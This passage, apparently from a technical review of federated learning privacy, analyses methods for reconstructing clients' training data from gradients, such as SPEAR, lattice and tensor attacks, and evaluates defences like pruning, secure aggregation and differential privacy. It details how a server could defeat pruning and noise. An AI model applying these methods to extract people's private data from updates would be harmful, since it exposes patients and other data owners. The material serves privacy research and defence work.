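In practice, the server does not know which neurons ignore the same example, so it guesses:

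1. It factors the weight gradient into L, with B columns, and R, with B rows, by singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation.
2. It picks B − 1 rows of L at random and computes the direction q perpendicular to all of them.
3. It multiplies L by q and keeps q if enough of the results are zero. With 400 neurons, a threshold of 39.5% rejects a correct direction less than once in 100,000 times.
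4. It selects B independent directions with the most zeros, scales them with the bias gradient and solves for the examples.
5. It runs these examples through the layer and checks that the zeros in the error signals coincide with the inactive neurons. If they do not, it swaps in other directions or keeps sampling.

In the small example, a wrong guess such as neurons 1 and 3 also gives two zeros, because each direction is perpendicular to the rows that produced it. In a layer with 200 neurons and a batch of 20, a wrong direction is guaranteed only 19 zeros, while a correct one has about 100.

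Dimitrov and colleagues prove that exactly one matrix converts L and R into the real D and X. This does not prove that recovery is unique, because another batch with the same gradient would have its own conversion matrix. Recovery is unique only if the zeros rule out every such batch.

### The cost of guessing

A random choice of B − 1 neurons all ignore a given example with probability 1/2^(B−1). Finding a suitable set for every example takes about

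2^(B−1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/B)

attempts on average. For a batch of 16 this is about 110,000, and *SPEAR* raises the estimate to 180,000 to allow for sets with redundant rows. The cost roughly doubles with each added example, so a batch of 100 would need about 3 × 10³⁰ attempts.

The layer must also have more than about twice as many neurons as the batch has examples, because each example needs at least B − 1 inactive neurons, where B is the batch size, and on average only half of the neurons are inactive. This condition follows from the failure bound in *SPEAR* and is stricter than the paper's description of success as highly probable when the batch is smaller than the number of neurons. The bound covers only whether the correct directions are among the candidates, not whether the server selects them.

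The inactive neurons must also have independent error signals. In a two-layer network with one output, neurons that are active on the same examples have proportional error signals, so together they provide only one independent signal.

Within these limits, and with 200 neurons per layer, the attack exactly recovered 99% of batches of 20 images on each of four image collections, including photographs of 720 × 720 pixels, in under three minutes per batch. On 256 × 256 photographs, its average reconstruction quality was 124 dB, compared with 20 dB for gradient matching, even though gradient matching was also given the labels.

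At the same width, the success rate fell to 63% for batches of 24, because more batches needed over two billion attempts, the cap Dimitrov and colleagues set. With a layer of 2,000 neurons, recovery took about a twentieth as many attempts, and they recovered every batch they tested. They put the practical limit at about 25 examples per batch.

Training doesn't remove the weakness. On a network trained on handwritten digits, the attack usually needed fewer attempts than before training, though it did slightly worse at a stage of training when some examples activated most of the neurons.

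Gradient matching can reduce the guesswork. The server makes rough reconstructions, uses them to estimate which neurons are most clearly inactive for each example, and samples only from those neurons. In a test, this recovered all ten batches of 50 examples and six of ten batches of 100. In the four failures, more than 97 of the 100 directions were correct. This version uses outside knowledge about images to guide the search, but it computes the final answer from the gradient.

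The method also works on later fully connected layers followed by ReLU, where it recovers features instead of raw data. For a pretrained VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier, the recovered features improved the reconstructed images, which were still approximate.

### Searching for directions instead of guessing them

*SPEAR++* (Bakarsky and colleagues, 2025) replaces the random guesses with a search based on dictionary learning, the problem of expressing data as combinations of a few unknown building blocks. Here, the task is to find directions q for which Lq has as many zeros as possible.

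The number of zeros in Lq gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so the server instead minimises the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Lq. It keeps q at length one, since otherwise the minimum would always be q = 0. Each search starts from a random direction, and the server sorts and scales the results as before. The search is iterative, but it looks for directions with B entries rather than for images, and the server still recovers the data by solving linear equations.

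The table shows how often the attack recovered batches of CIFAR-10 photographs from the first-layer gradient of a fully connected ReLU classifier. A batch counts as recovered if its average quality exceeds 90 dB.

| Neurons | Small batch | Medium batch | Large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% at 20 | 77% at 25 | 25% at 30 |
| 1,000 | 100% at 65 | 41% at 100 | 0% at 150 |
| 4,000 | 100% at 100 | 100% at 150 | 7% at 210 |

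When the layer has too few neurons for the batch, the search finds false minima that match no real column of error signals. Bakarsky and colleagues observe that the largest recoverable batch grows slightly more slowly than the width, but the gap appears larger in their results. With a different optimiser, the widest layer reached 77% at a batch size of 210, the same rate as the narrowest layer at 25. The widest layer had twenty times as many neurons, but the batch was only about eight times as large.

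They also conclude that the running time is polynomial in the batch size. Their experiments do not establish this, because they used a million starting points for every batch and reported no running times. Dictionary learning is NP-hard in general, but known algorithms solve it efficiently with high probability under suitable conditions.

Neither attack needs to isolate examples, so the convex-hull bound does not apply to them, as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi acknowledge. They put the limit of SPEAR++ at about 65 examples for 1,000 neurons, but the table shows that SPEAR++ fully recovered 41% of batches of 100 examples.

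### If all active error signals were equal

In *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, Li and colleagues assume that every non-zero error signal equals one. Each row of the weight gradient, multiplied by B, is then the unweighted sum of the examples that activate that row's neuron. Recovering the examples from such sums is the hidden subset sum problem, which cryptographers have studied for decades.

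Take the examples (2, 1) and (4, 5) again, with one neuron that responds to both, one to the first and one to the second. The sums are (6, 6), (2, 1) and (4, 5). They satisfy a relation with small whole-number coefficients:

row 1 − row 2 − row 3 = 0

The columns of D must satisfy the same relation. Apart from the all-zero column, only two columns of zeros and ones satisfy it: (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). These are the real activation patterns, so the server can solve for the examples.

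For larger problems, the server scales the data to whole numbers and finds such relations with lattice reduction, a family of algorithms that find short whole-number vectors. It then looks for vectors of zeros and ones that satisfy all the relations. The server can use a subset of the neurons, about 2B for the oldest of the three algorithms tested and about B² for the others.

Li and colleagues report an error of exactly zero for batches of ten photographs, digits or shopping records. They also recovered 40 pictures of cats, which shows that repeated labels don't prevent recovery. The amount of computation grows roughly as B⁹, where B is the batch size, so doubling the batch multiplies it by about 500.

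The assumption does not hold for ordinary gradients. An example's error signal depends on its label, its prediction and the weights of later layers, so it normally differs between examples and neurons, and it can be negative. Li and colleagues call the assumption a simplification and expect the general problem to be much harder. They show that the activation patterns can be recovered when everything else is known, but not that the attack works on a gradient from normal training.

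They also use the B⁹ running time to explain why other attacks get worse on larger batches. But that is the running time of particular algorithms, not a lower bound for every attack.

### A tensor with only one decomposition

Wang and colleagues do not rely on zeros. They consider a two-layer network without biases, in which the server draws the first layer's weights from a normal distribution and sets all m output weights to 1/m. Up to a constant factor, the derivative for output weight j is

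g_j = Σ_i r_i σ(w_j · x_i)

where w_j holds the weights of neuron j and r_i is the prediction error for example i. In a wide network, r_i barely depends on any one neuron. The derivatives are then samples of a single function g(w), measured at m random points.

Stein's lemma lets the server estimate the average derivatives of this function without differentiating it. For a standard normal variable Z, the average of Z × g(Z) equals the average first derivative of g. If g(z) = z³, both are 3. Similarly, the average of (Z³ − 3Z) × g(Z) equals the average third derivative, which is 6 for the same function.

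With the multidimensional version of this polynomial, the server obtains an estimate of a three-dimensional array of numbers, or third-order tensor:

T_klm = Σ_i c_i x_ik x_il x_im

Here x_ik is entry k of example i, and c_i is an unknown weight.

A third-order array is necessary because a second-order one has the same ambiguity as the gradient's factorisation. With equal weights, the sum of x_ik x_il is the identity matrix both for the examples (1, 0) and (0, 1) and for the examples (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The third-order sums differ, with a first entry of 1 for the first pair and −0.296 for the second. In general, a third-order tensor of this form has only one decomposition if the examples are linearly independent.

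Recovery also depends on the activation function. With a quadratic activation, the gradient reveals only a weighted sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ, which does not determine the examples. ReLU works, but its average third derivative is zero by symmetry, so the server has to use fourth-order information. An example that the network predicts almost exactly is hard to recover because its weight c_i is close to zero.

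Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the average error for input vectors with d entries and length one. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and factors for the batch size, the bound is about √(d/m), where m is the number of neurons, and it is larger if the examples are nearly dependent. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many neurons. The theorem applies only to batches of up to roughly the fourth root of d examples, which is about seven for 32 × 32 colour images.

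They describe the examples as identifiable from a single gradient. At any finite width, however, the tensor is an estimate, and the theorem gives only approximate recovery. Their main tests used 5,000 neurons and batches of two artificial examples.

The deep-network version needs more control over the weights. The server sets all but the last two layers to pass the input along unchanged, so extra depth neither helps nor hurts recovery in the analysis. With ReLU, the first layer stores the positive and negative parts of each input separately, which takes at least 2d neurons, and a later layer recombines them. This requires an active server, one that chooses the weights, so the result does not show that an ordinary deep network is vulnerable.

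### Counting and computational hardness

A batch of B examples has B(d + 1) unknowns, counting one label each. Wang and colleagues note that recovery requires at least as many parameters:

B(d + 1) ≤ number of parameters

The two-layer network has m(d + 1) parameters, so the condition requires only at least as many neurons as examples. This is necessary but far from sufficient, because a network with no activation function can easily satisfy it and still reveal only a weighted sum of the examples.

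Efficient recovery of batches is compatible with their remark that gradient inversion is NP-complete even for one example, because that result concerns the hardest networks and weights and allows easy special cases. For example, if the first layer is fully connected and its gradient is not zero, the server can read off the input or at least its direction. The hardest cases are therefore more likely to involve a first-layer gradient of zero or a different kind of first layer. The server in the tensor method avoids such cases by choosing the weights.

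### What the affine constraint adds

Bouros and Liavas show that dividing each row of the weight gradient by its bias gradient gives an affine combination of the examples, which is a mixture whose coefficients sum to one. This narrows the search for the examples from a linear space of dimension B to a flat space of dimension B − 1 that need not pass through the origin.

In the first example of this section, the three divided rows are (3, 3), (2, 1) and (4, 5). They lie on one line, which excludes the false example (2, 4) but not (6, 9). The linear space they span is the whole plane, so it excludes neither.

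Because many batches still fit, Bouros and Liavas add the constraint to gradient matching. In the hard version, the server searches only the estimated space. In the soft version, it searches all images but penalises their distance from that space. They compared both versions with the corresponding linear constraints, using the perceptual error LPIPS, where lower is better. The table gives the soft version's errors for a three-layer fully connected network with LeakyReLU.

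| Images and batch size | No subspace constraint | Linear | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 0.153 | 0.107 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 | 0.481 | 0.263 | 0.139 |
| CIFAR-10, 256 | 0.599 | 0.585 | 0.581 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16 | 0.115 | 0.030 | 0.054 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 128 | 0.406 | 0.127 | 0.092 |

The linear constraint accounts for most of the gain on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The affine constraint helps further in some cases and hurts in others. Each result is an average over only five batches.

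In exact arithmetic, the affine constraint keeps the real batch and rules out everything the linear one does. Where it does worse than the linear constraint, the cause must be the search or errors in the estimated space. Its large advantage at 64 is hard to explain by the added information alone, since it removes only one of 64 dimensions. It probably also makes the search easier.

Both constraints need enough active neurons. With ReLU on Tiny ImageNet, at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few to estimate that layer's space for a batch of 16 or more. At batch sizes of 32 and above, both constraints did worse than an older attack that separates the mixed examples by their statistical independence.

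When several reconstructions converged to the same image, it helped to assume a larger batch than the real one. For CIFAR-10 with ReLU, searching for 32 images when the real batch had 16 lowered the soft affine error from 0.161 to 0.034. This error covers only the best 16 reconstructions, so an attacker would have to recognise and discard the others to match it.

### Comparing the assumptions

| Method | What selects the factors | Batch size reached | Guarantee | Cost |
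|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR | Zeros from ReLU | About 25, or 100 with gradient matching | Finds the correct directions with high probability in a wide layer | Roughly doubles with each example |
| SPEAR++ | Zeros from ReLU | 65 with 1,000 neurons, 150 with 4,000 | None proved for network gradients | One million searches of 500 steps |
| Hidden subset sum | Equal non-zero error signals | 40 under this assumption | Likely success under conditions on the scaled data | About B⁹ |
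| Tensor decomposition | Independent examples and chosen weights | 2 in the main tests | Error falls as width grows | Proportional to B × neurons × inputs |
| Affine constraint | Does not select them, only narrows the search | Approximate results up to 256 | None | 25,000 steps of gradient matching |

SPEAR, SPEAR++ and the tensor method require linearly independent examples, so the batch cannot be larger than the number of inputs to the layer. This limit hardly matters for photographs, but for a table with 18 input columns, the batch can have at most 18 records. Recovering and subtracting one record at a time does not have this limit.

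## What exact recovery implies for privacy risk and defences

The privacy risk depends on whether the gradient determines the data uniquely, what the server receives, and what the attacker already knows about the data. The data may therefore stay private even when only one input fits the gradient, or be exposed even when many do.

To compute a unique solution, an attacker needs an update from one client, or a sum over few enough examples to separate. Its values must be precise enough to solve the equations. The attacker also needs the weights at which the client computed the update, unless the attack only divides the gradients of a fully connected layer. A passive FedSGD server has all of this unless the clients add noise or hide their individual updates.

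### Approximate recovery from an ambiguous gradient

Badiya and colleagues studied vision transformers that clients fine-tune by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes most of a pretrained model and trains small added matrices. For the model they attacked, this cuts the derivatives a client sends from about 21 million to 3.5 million. Searches from different starting points ended at different images with nearly the same gradient, and these images often had patches in the wrong places.

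The server was then allowed to add trainable position embeddings throughout the network. For single CIFAR-10 images, an attack that uses an image generator improved from 15.77 to 25.91 dB. Two attacks without a generator reached only 12.03 and 16.62 dB with the same additional gradients. The generator provided information about what photographs look like, and the position gradients indicated where the parts of the image belonged.

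On 128 × 128 photographs of faces, average quality rose from 11.71 to 19.54 dB. The reconstructions are still far from exact copies, but Badiya and colleagues report that the attack recovered people's identities. They pretrained the generator on CelebA-HQ, which is derived from the same source as the clients' photographs. They say the two sets of images did not overlap, but an attacker may not have such a closely matched collection.

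The paper describes the server as honest-but-curious because the server discloses the architecture to its clients. Under the stricter definition used earlier, the server is active because its choice of architecture helps the attack. Clients would have little reason to object to the modified model, since it classified CIFAR-10 images with 97.8% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the original.

### Several local steps

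Some exact recovery is still possible in FedAvg, even though the server receives the sum of several gradients and has the weights for only the first. Suppose a client trains on one example and the network begins with a fully connected layer with biases. Each step then adds a multiple of the same input x to a neuron's weights.

Suppose a neuron receives the same input, x = (2, −1, 3), in two steps of plain gradient descent with step size 0.1, and its error signal is 0.5 in the first step and 0.3 in the second. Its weights change by −0.1 × 0.8 × x = (−0.16, 0.08, −0.24) and its bias by −0.08. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change recovers x. This works for any number of steps of plain gradient descent, unless the error signals sum to zero. Optimisers that rescale each derivative separately, such as Adam, break the proportion between the weight changes and x.

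When a client takes several local training steps before sending its update, later layers are harder to invert because their inputs change whenever the weights before them change. Dividing the weight update by the bias update then gives a weighted average of the features from different steps. In a convolutional first layer, the gradient constraints require the error signals at every position, summed over the steps, and these depend on weights the server never sees. R-GAP and R-CONV are therefore exact only for a single step.

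When there are several examples, a neuron isolates one only if no other example activates it at any step. According to *Hear No Evil* (2025), researchers turned to attacks by active servers because examples are hard to separate after many local steps.

A passive server can still approximate the missing weights by simulating the client's training. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) used this idea to recover more than 50% of clients' images accurately in some settings, compared with 10% for earlier methods.

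Attackers can recover text even after more local training. *SOMP* (2026) attacked updates from clients that had trained GPT-2, a language model, on film reviews in batches of four. The table gives the overlap in single words between the recovered and real text, where 100 is a complete match.

| Passes through the client's data | Step size | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 99.1 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 95.3 |
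| 20 | 0.0001 | 95.7 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 99.8 |

A small step size keeps the weights close to their starting values, so the update resembles a sum of gradients at weights the server knows. This probably explains the higher overlap in the last row. Guo and colleagues found that FedAvg resists gradient matching on images and recommend local training with several steps. The number of steps alone is a poor measure of protection, because the step size also matters.

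Local steps offer little protection against an active server. In *Leak and Learn* (2024), an attack that modified the model leaked 58.4% of CIFAR-10 images after eight local steps, compared with 59.8% under FedSGD, where the inserted layer was twice as large.

### Larger batches and secure aggregation

Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of gradient matching that grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of values per image. The bound applies to the total distance between the reconstructed and real batches, so it does not support their conclusion that larger batches make reconstructions worse. If every pixel is wrong by 0.1, that distance also grows with the square root of the number of pixels in the batch, although no single image gets worse. The theorem also assumes a strongly convex objective, which has only one minimum, so it cannot describe batches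 whose recovery is not unique.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel when the server sums the updates. In FedSGD, the sum of the updates from four clients with one image each is the gradient of a batch of those four images, up to a constant factor.

Badiya and colleagues' results match this closely. For their attack with the additional position gradients, the table gives SSIM, which measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images, and LPIPS, which measures perceptual error.

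| Images in the sum | One client | Four clients with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | SSIM 0.628, LPIPS 0.042 | SSIM 0.593, LPIPS 0.046 |
| 16 | SSIM 0.244, LPIPS 0.103 | SSIM 0.247, LPIPS 0.100 |

Secure aggregation therefore affects recovery in the same way as a larger batch, and it also hides which client an image came from. The number of clients needed to prevent recovery depends on the network. With four images from each of four clients, this attack on a vision transformer averaged only 13.5 dB, but Badiya and colleagues report that it still recovered recognisable images. Other methods can separate batches of 100 exactly in wide fully connected ReLU layers.

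If only two participants contribute and both see the combined update, secure aggregation does not hide either one's update from the other, because each can subtract its own contribution. The Swedish pilot had only two healthcare providers.

An active server can also get around the protection. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) describes an attack in which the server sends different weights to different clients, so that only one returns a non-zero gradient and the sum equals that client's gradient.

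### Gradient matching on modern image models

Valadi and colleagues tested attacks by a passive server on image classifiers in their standard ImageNet configurations. They gave the attacker favourable conditions, with a single 224 × 224 image, a known label and no dropout (the random switching-off of neurons during training). They repeated the attacks with many settings.

| Model | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
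|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Coarse structure and colours |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Weak traces of colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Weak traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost only noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost only noise |

With two images in the batch, the SSIM for Swin-T fell to 0.108 and the reconstructions were almost entirely noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when clients trained them in the usual way. Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction by gradient matching is unlikely for modern, performance-optimised image models.

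The paper acknowledges limits to its evidence. Its experiments used one target image per setting and excluded learned image priors. The ImageNet target was chosen on Swin-T, which may have favoured that model's weaknesses. The paper also warns that small convolutional networks for medical images resemble designs it found vulnerable.

They also left out closed-form attacks, which could change the result for ViT-B/16. This model cuts the image into 196 patches and turns each patch x_p into

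z_p = Wx_p + b + e_p

where e_p is the position embedding. If the client trains these embeddings, the gradient of e_p is the error signal δ_p. The gradient of W is Σ_p δ_p x_pᵀ. The server therefore knows every coefficient in a linear system for the patches.

Each embedding has 768 entries, so there are 768 equations for the 196 unknown values at each place within the patches. If the 196 error signals are linearly independent, exactly one image satisfies the system, and the server can compute it by least squares. Poor conditioning could still make the result inaccurate, and with two images the position gradients give only the sum of their error signals. But for a single image, the failure of gradient matching on ViT-B/16 is not evidence that the image cannot be recovered from the gradient.

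The other classifiers have no such shortcut if they lack trainable absolute position embeddings. Many convolutional classifiers average their features over all positions before the last layer, so division recovers only those averages. The layer-by-layer methods then have no starting point.

Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to other kinds of data. Networks for tabular data, such as the patient records in the Swedish pilot, often begin with a fully connected layer, the type of layer for which closed-form recovery works best.

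### Defences that remove equations

Removing the biases does not prevent recovery, because the later layers or a one-dimensional search can supply the missing factor.

A developer could instead make the first layer rank-deficient, for example by using fewer filters or a larger stride. No attack could then recover the image uniquely from the gradient alone. But the layer's outputs must still contain whatever the network needs for its task. In face recognition, this includes what distinguishes one face from another, so an attacker who recovers the outputs may identify the person even without the exact pixels. Cutting skip connections raises the same problem, and the evidence for it comes from gradient matching.

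Gradient pruning sets the smallest derivatives to zero before the client sends the gradient. *SoK* concludes that even such simple processing can be an effective defence. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, tested pruning on a ResNet-18 with sigmoids and CIFAR-10 images. Pruning 90% of the derivatives lowered the SSIM of the images recovered by three gradient-matching attacks below 0.04. CI-Net, an attack based on a generative model, still reached 0.85.

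Division can also still work after pruning, because each neuron's weight gradient in a fully connected layer is a scaled copy of the input. In the earlier example with x = (2, −1, 3) and δ = (0.5, −0.2), the three derivatives smallest in magnitude, out of eight, all come from the second neuron. Pruning them leaves the first neuron's weight and bias gradients intact, so the server still recovers the whole input.

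Exact recovery remains possible under heavier pruning when the layer is wider. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons with normally distributed error signals, and the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the client prunes the smallest 90% of the weight derivatives, a pixel is lost only if its derivative is pruned at every neuron, which happens for pixel values below about 0.3. The server recovers the other pixels exactly and can infer that the missing ones are dark. The bias derivatives it needs also survive, because pixel values are at most 1, so a neuron's weight derivatives never exceed its bias derivative in magnitude.

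### Noise in a fully connected layer

Suppose the client adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to every derivative. If the gradient comes from a single example, the server receives r_j = δ_j x + n_j as row j of the weight gradient, where n_j is the noise, and s_j, a noisy copy of δ_j, as entry j of the bias gradient.

If the server divides r_j by s_j, the noise in s_j scales every pixel by the same factor, which changes the brightness of the image. The noise in r_j makes the image grainy, with an error of about σ/|δ_j| per pixel when σ is small compared with |δ_j|.

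The server can reduce the grain by combining all the rows with least squares:

x̂ = Σ_j s_j r_j / Σ_j s_j²

When the noise in s_j is small, the error is approximately Σ_j δ_j n_j / ‖δ‖², which has a standard deviation of σ/‖δ‖ per pixel. For 100 neurons, each with |δ_j| = 0.01, and σ = 0.001, using all the rows instead of one reduces the error from 0.1 (20 dB) to 0.01 (40 dB).

Bouros and Liavas weight each divided row by the square of its bias gradient when they estimate the space that contains the batch. For a single example, the weighted average of the rows is given by the least-squares formula above.

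The same reasoning shows why noise larger than the gradient may not be enough. Let the layer have m neurons and d inputs, let r be the root-mean-square pixel value, and let R be the length of the whole noise vector divided by the length of the gradient. If this layer supplies most of the gradient, then R ≈ σ√(md) / (‖δ‖ r√d), and the error per pixel is

σ/‖δ‖ ≈ rR/√m

The noise is spread over all md derivatives, while the signal from one example has rank one. A server can exploit this by taking the leading singular vector of the weight gradient, even when the noise is much larger than the individual bias gradients.

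Bouros and Liavas tested recovery from noisy gradients on batches of 32 images. They clipped each example's gradient to a length of 1 and reported the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio, where 0 dB means the noise is as strong as the gradient. At least some images remained recognisable down to about 0 dB on a three-layer fully connected network, and down to about −15 dB on VGG-16, where the noise has about 32 times the power of the gradient.

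Layer width may explain part of the difference. The hidden layers in the first network have 512 neurons, while the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 has 4,096. This eightfold increase offsets 9 dB of additional noise, according to the formula for a single example.

### Noise in a whole network

*Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions* extends this kind of calculation to any network. Its inversion influence function estimates how far a small disturbance of the gradient moves the reconstruction.

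Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the gradient with respect to the input, with one row per input value and one column per parameter. Changing the input by a small amount e changes the gradient by about Jᵀe. An ideal gradient-matching attack therefore chooses e to bring Jᵀe as close as possible to n, which gives

e = (JJᵀ)⁻¹ J n

The influence function is the length of e. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error is σ² Σ_i 1/λ_i, where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ.

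For a fully connected first layer with a fixed error signal, every eigenvalue is ‖δ‖², and the formula again gives an error of σ/‖δ‖ per input value. A pattern whose eigenvalue is zero has no effect on the gradient, as in a rank-deficient layer. If the eigenvalue is close to zero, a little noise hides the pattern well.

How well noise protects an image depends on the noise's direction. In tests on LeNet, noise of the same size led to very different recovery errors, and sometimes left the image fully recognisable. With the same amount of noise on a trained network, some handwritten digits were also much easier to recover than average, so an average error can hide serious leaks for a few people.

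Drawing the starting weights uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 also left images more vulnerable to recovery than two common methods that scale the weights to the size of each layer.

The influence function assumes that a single input matches the gradient best, and it covers only small changes around the real input, so it cannot detect twins or shifted copies. When JJᵀ has eigenvalues near zero, the paper adds a small constant to it and tunes that constant to fit measured errors, so those predictions are not fully independent of the attacks.

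### Differential privacy and its cost

Tests against known attacks cannot rule out a better attack. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds for any attack, because it limits how much any one example can affect what the client sends. Adding or removing an example changes the probability of any set of messages by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant δ. The limit also holds for everything the server computes from the message, whatever prior knowledge it uses.

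The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a length of at most C, sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC, where z is the noise multiplier.

Clipping also limits closed-form recovery. For a single example, it keeps ‖δ‖‖x‖ at or below C, so the least-squares error is at least z‖x‖ per pixel. For a 32 × 32 colour image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.55, ‖x‖ is about 30. With z = 0.1, the error per pixel is therefore at least about three times the whole brightness range, which is too large for least squares to recover the image.

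The formal guarantee is still weak at z = 0.1. Adding one example can shift the message by C, which is ten standard deviations of the noise, so a server that already has a copy of a record could confirm that the client used it. For Bouros and Liavas's fully connected network at 0 dB, z was 0.0046, so the shift could be 217 standard deviations. They acknowledge that their noise levels may give weak guarantees.

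More noise also makes the model less accurate. The table gives Ren and Zhang's results on CIFAR-10, with SSIM for a basic gradient-matching attack and for CI-Net.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Gradient matching | CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.375 | 0.987 |
| Pruning 90% of derivatives | 89.7% | 0.032 | 0.851 |
| DP-SGD, noise scale 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.096 | 0.944 |
| DP-SGD, noise scale 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.128 | 0.293 |
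| Their method, cosine 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.026 | 0.242 |

At the lower noise scale, DP-SGD lowered accuracy by four percentage points and barely affected CI-Net. At the higher scale, accuracy fell by six points both here and on chest X-rays, where it went from 91.2% to 85.0%.

Ren and Zhang's method adds noise only at right angles to the gradient, scaled so that the cosine similarity between the true and the sent gradient equals a chosen value. At a similarity of 0.2, for example, the noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient.

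None of the five attacks tested was closed-form. By the formula for a single image in a fully connected layer, 1,000 neurons would reduce the error to about 0.55 × 4.9/√1000 = 0.085 per pixel, or 21 dB. The image would be grainy but probably recognisable. A defence that stops gradient matching can therefore fail against an attack that averages the noise across neurons.

Ren and Zhang also state that, if no example's gradient is too large compared with the average, their method has the same differential privacy budget as DP-SGD. This cannot be true of the algorithm they give. At a cosine of 0.2, the sent gradient is always exactly five times as long as the true one. If adding an example changes the true gradient's length from 1 to 2, the sent gradient's length changes from 5 to 10. A server that knows the rest of the batch can therefore tell with certainty whether the example was included.
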